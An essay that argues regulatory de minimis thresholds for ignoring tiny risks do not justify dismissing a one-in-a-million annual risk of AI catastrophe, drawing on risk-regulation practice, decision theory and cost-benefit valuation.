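A sceptic could put the risk of AI catastrophe below one in a million per year, as the superforecasters of 2022 did for extinction before 2030. The sceptic might then argue that everyone may ignore the risk. This argument needs three premises: that regulators ignore risks that small, that they are right to do so, and that their reason applies equally to AI.

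### What regulators leave out

Regulators do ignore very small risks to individuals. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) lists many US examples. EPA does not require a company to clean up an inactive waste site if a heavily exposed person's lifetime cancer risk is below one in a million. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration does not regulate a workplace carcinogen if the risk over a working life is well below one in a thousand. Exceptions include the Delaney Clause and HSE's rule that operators must take reasonably practicable precautions even below its floor.

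Some American design rules come closer to what the sceptic needs, because they set aside improbable events, however bad those events would be. Army engineers design many levees to hold back a flood that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year, and building codes typically aim to prevent collapse in earthquakes up to the size expected once in 475 years. But these cut-offs are thousands of times higher than one in a million, so they reflect how much protection a community will pay for more than a belief that larger floods do not matter. They are also stricter when more is at stake. Levees around cities usually have to withstand roughly the worst flood in 500 years.

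Limits on large accidents are much stricter than limits on a single death. HSE's guidance for chemical sites puts the broadly acceptable level at a hundredth of the limit line. If both lines extended to 830 million deaths, the floor would be about 1 in 8 trillion per year, and a risk of one in a million would be about 8 million times higher than that. The exact figure is unreliable at that scale. But a regulator whose limits tighten as the death toll rises does not have one floor for every hazard, so the sceptic cannot simply apply the floor for a single death.

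### Why regulators have floors

One reason for a floor is to save effort. An agency faces more hazards than it can study, and a quick estimate of the risk to one person can spare it a full analysis. Adler thinks this is the most promising justification for floors, but warns that a shortcut can skip analysis that is worth doing, as deciding every case by coin toss would. Nobody has a good method for telling which shortcuts are worthwhile, since checking whether one gives the right answer can require the analysis it was meant to avoid.

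Saving effort is a poor reason to ignore a risk of AI catastrophe, even one as low as HSE's floor. At that level, a risk to everyone alive means about 8,300 expected deaths a year, and preventing them would be worth far more than any study of the risk would cost.

Adler also considers whether a clear cut-off could restrain officials who would misapply a vaguer rule, but points out that it can also be hard to check whether officials have followed a cut-off. A rule could be just as clear if it set a stricter limit for risks that could kill more people.

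Another reason is that nobody can detect the effects of a very small risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, recount how the philosopher Martin Peterson rejected this reason in 2002, using an example from Sven Ove Hansson. Three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, but from different starting levels. In groups of 1,000 people, the results would be:

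| Substance | Deaths without exposure | Deaths with exposure | What an investigator can tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | About 0 | 5 | Which people the substance killed |
| B | 10 | 15 | That it killed about five, but not which |
| C | 100 | 105 | Nothing, because the rise could be chance |

The substances are equally dangerous, so it would be odd to ignore only C. Adler adds that courts need to trace a death to its cause, whereas regulators try to prevent the death. In any case, the reason does not carry over to AI, because a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be obvious.

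Regulators may also ignore a risk because the expected harm is trivial. This was roughly the FDA's position on cancer from drug residues, and Lundgren and Stefánsson cite a definition by Joseph Fiksel that sets the floor by expected harm rather than probability. That is a good reason to ignore a tiny risk to a few people, but not a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance per year, because its 8,300 expected deaths exceed the yearly deaths on British roads when HSE wrote its 1992 text.

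The sceptic's last option is to argue that sufficiently improbable outcomes do not count, however large they are. That principle would apply equally to extinction and to a single death. None of the other reasons would, so the argument for ignoring AI catastrophe depends on this principle.

### Whether improbable outcomes count

Peterson defended a version of this principle. He thought any exact threshold would be arbitrary, since there is no reason to ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. He concluded that a boundary exists but is vague, and said that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible.

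Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether a risk may be ignored depends on how many people bear it. If 100 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the expected number of deaths is 0.01, and the group might reasonably ignore the risk. If 10²⁰ people each face a 1 in a trillion chance, the expected number is 100 million. Lundgren and Stefánsson accept that Peterson may have meant the threshold for a negligible probability to vary with the context, but then no single probability is negligible in every context.

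Adler looked for a probability threshold in the main families of moral theory and found no good case for one, at least for a decision-maker with unlimited powers of reasoning. If policies should be judged by the welfare they can be expected to produce, an outcome with probability *p* enters the calculation like this:

expected welfare = *p* × (welfare if it happens) + (1 − *p*) × (welfare if it does not)

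As *p* falls, the outcome gets less weight, but the formula does not change at one in a million or anywhere else.

Adler challenges the idea that a threshold fits better with theories based on rights because a very small risk wrongs no one. In his counterexample, a person plays Russian roulette with someone else, for thrills, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes, the player has surely wronged the victim.

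Most people would allow some risks for the sake of their benefits, and Adler shows that this does not require a threshold either. Suppose a factory can save $70 million a year by using a dirtier process that causes ten more deaths. At $6 million per life, the harm is $60 million:

| Change to the example | Highest individual risk | Saving | Harm | Saving ÷ harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 10,000 | $70 million | $60 million | 1.2 |
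| Risk 100 times smaller | 1 in a million | $70 million | $600,000 | 117 |
| Risk and saving both 100 times smaller | 1 in a million | $700,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |

Someone who believes in a right not to be killed would demand benefits much larger than the harm, so they would reject the original process but might accept it with the smaller risk. They would also reject the version in the last row, even though nobody's risk exceeds one in a million. Adler left some theories unresolved, including versions of the view that morality rests on a hypothetical contract.

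A simpler objection from Lundgren and Stefánsson applies to any rule that ignores small risks completely. Suppose a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the rule treats the paints as equally good, though one is safer. A defender of the rule can use ignored risks to break ties. But Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, finds that the amended rule still ranks a worse option above a better one in more complicated cases.

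### Many negligible risks

Small risks can add up to near-certain harm. Suppose a country has 10,000 towns of 1,000 people, and a new chemical gives each resident a one-in-a-million chance of death. In any one town, the chance that somebody dies is about 1 in 1,000, so each council might ignore it. Across the country, the expected number of deaths is ten, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000.

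Lundgren and Stefánsson use this kind of case to pose a dilemma. If each council applies the floor separately, the country treats an almost certain death as negligible. If the government applies it to everyone, it has to consider the whole population over time and every other chemical it may later approve. No real agency can do that, and trying would take the effort that the floor was supposed to save. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, had already warned that the actual floor could differ greatly from the official one, and wanted regulators to judge their whole portfolio of risks.

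*Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) reports that Terje Aven and a colleague, Seif, defended the floor as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". A regulator can also reduce the problem by setting the floor with a margin. If it expects to approve 1,000 chemicals and wants to keep the total risk below one in a million, it can limit each to one in a billion. It needs only a rough idea of how many chemicals it will approve, so the dilemma is less damaging for ordinary regulation than Lundgren and Stefánsson suggest.

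For AI, the number of models is harder to predict. If developers released 1,000 models a year and each had a separate one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, every model would be at the floor, but the total risk would be about 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times HSE's ceiling for the public.

### How the outcomes are divided

A threshold for outcomes also needs a rule about what counts as one outcome. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) illustrates this with a game in which a player receives a randomly chosen whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. If the largest prize is $1,999,998, each of the 2 million possible results has a probability of 1 in 2 million. Someone who ignored every outcome with a probability below one in a million would therefore ignore all of them, even though the player can lose at most $1 and wins about $1 million on average.

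A sceptic could also make any risk of catastrophe negligible by dividing it into small enough parts. Kosonen points out that extinction by asteroid in the next 100 years could be split into extinction between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055, extinction in the following hour, and so on. The expert panel's 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over some 650,000 hours, is about 1 in 13 million per hour.

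In a more careful version of the principle, which Kosonen calls tail discounting, a decision-maker ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a small probability at each end. Splitting an outcome into hours does not change the ranking, so it no longer makes a risk small enough to ignore. With a threshold of one in a million, the decision-maker would still count a 5% chance of extinction, but could ignore a total chance of extinction below one in a million if no other outcome was as bad.

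With this repair, a person may value a combination of two gambles differently from its parts, because combining them can push the chance of a prize below the threshold. Kosonen shows that a series of trades can lead such a person to pay for something they could have kept for free. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that any procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore will either produce some of the extreme verdicts it was meant to prevent or lead to circular preferences.

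### Thresholds far below any regulator's

Defenders of the principle have a good reason to accept these problems, because the alternative can look worse. *Paper summary* describes an example from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. A person with one year to live can swap it for a ticket that very probably gives ten years of life but otherwise kills at once. Further tickets offer much longer lives at slightly worse odds. Suppose each swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance of survival by 0.999. Every swap looks worth making, but after about 13,800 of them the chance of survival is one in a million. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory must either turn down some excellent swap or accept almost certain death for a chance at a big enough prize.

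In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) would avoid such gambles by treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. According to Kosonen, Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, slightly less than the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row. Monton thinks people may choose their own threshold within reasonable limits.

HSE's floor is 2 billion times higher than Monton's threshold. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction before 2030, about 1 in 8 million per year, is about 240 million times higher than the threshold. Even the British frequency-fatality line, extended to an AI catastrophe, allows a risk 24,000 times higher. Monton's threshold applies to a single decision and the other figures are annual, but the gaps are so large that this difference is unimportant. Monton's defence of ignoring small probabilities, the best-known modern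 one, therefore does not support ignoring a risk of one in a million.

Older thresholds would support ignoring small risks. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore it. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. But a 1 in 10,000 risk every day adds up to a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which is enough to make many people buy life insurance.

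Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a different defence, based on evidence instead of a fixed number. Evidence is often too coarse to settle the probability of a very unlikely event, which can sometimes justify rounding that probability down to zero. This suits a claim with no evidence at all, such as the mugger's promise of magic. It is harder to apply to AI, because informed estimates run from one in a million to well over 10%, and rounding down would mean treating the lowest as certainly correct.

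### The total risk and the effect of one measure

Regulatory floors apply to the risk from an activity. They do not support a sceptic who accepts that the total risk is large but dismisses any one attempt to reduce it because a single measure will almost certainly make no difference. HSE's test for a new valve counts the deaths the valve would prevent, however few.

A rule that ignores outcomes below a threshold probability does not justify ignoring small reductions in a larger risk. If extinction has a 5% chance, it is well above the threshold, and it remains so after a measure cuts the chance to 4.9999999%. To dismiss the measure, a sceptic has to apply the threshold to the chance that the measure makes the difference. Kosonen tests this idea with an asteroid that many defence systems could try to hit. Each system has a tiny chance of success, but together they would almost certainly stop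 the asteroid. If every operator ignores the tiny chance that their own system succeeds, nobody fires and the asteroid hits the Earth.

Kosonen suggests that people should consider what they can achieve as a group. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Kosonen's argument, objects that a person can choose only among their own options, none of which includes the group's chance of success. But an operator who gives the small chance its ordinary weight does not need to think about the group. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 8.3 billion people is worth 8,300 expected lives, so firing is worthwhile even if nobody else fires.

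The digest also gives a cautious estimate for AI. If the chance of extinction by AI over the next century is 0.1%, and spending $1 billion on safety removes a hundredth of that risk, the spending lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 donors gave $10,000 each, the average donor would lower it by 1 in 10 billion. Applying a floor of one in a million to each donation would rule out the whole programme, even though it would save an expected 83,000 lives at about $12,000 each.

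Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a principle that dismisses work on long-term risks without also dismissing seatbelts and safer nuclear reactors. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that people wear seatbelts to reduce their risk over a lifetime of driving, which is much larger than one in a million, so wearing them does not show that people would make sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance. This is a fair point about people's intuitions, but it also suggests judging a safety measure as part of a programme.

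British cost-benefit practice can put a price on a very small reduction. Suppose a measure cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion:

8,300,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 8.3 expected lives

Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a report for HSE, give the value of preventing a fatality as £1.38 million in 2004 prices. The measure is then worth:

8.3 × £1.38 million ≈ £11.5 million

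British prices have risen by more than half since 2004. Adjusting for inflation alone would raise the value of preventing a fatality above £2 million and the benefit of the measure above £17 million. If an appraisal counted only the roughly 70 million people in Britain, the benefit would be 0.07 lives, or about £97,000 in 2004 prices.

In 2004 prices, the benefit to each person is about a seventh of a penny. Its small size is no reason to leave it out, because analysts calculate the value of preventing a fatality by adding up what many people would pay for small reductions in risk, without discarding any reduction for being too small.

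Chilton and colleagues also asked whether preventing deaths from some causes should be valued more highly. People especially dreaded murder, train accidents and fires in public places, but the low risk of such deaths could offset the dread. Part of the study recommended one value for all the causes it covered. None of those causes was a global catastrophe, so the £11.5 million figure does not settle whether the end of humanity is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

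Counting the reduction in full does not make it overwhelmingly important, since on these figures a measure that cost £1 billion would be a poor use of money. This changes if future generations count. Kosonen cites 10¹⁴ future lives as one of the more conservative estimates in the literature, and on that estimate the same reduction would save 100,000 expected lives, worth £138 billion. A small error in the probability could then justify enormous spending, and the worry about Pascal's mugging becomes more serious.

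An analyst would also need evidence for the one-in-a-billion figure. No forecaster's track record could confirm a probability that small, but the analyst could derive it from larger ones, for example by showing that a measure removes a millionth of a 0.1% risk. A mugger who promises happiness by magic can't derive a probability this way, so an appraiser could reject the promise for lack of evidence, without a rule against small probabilities.
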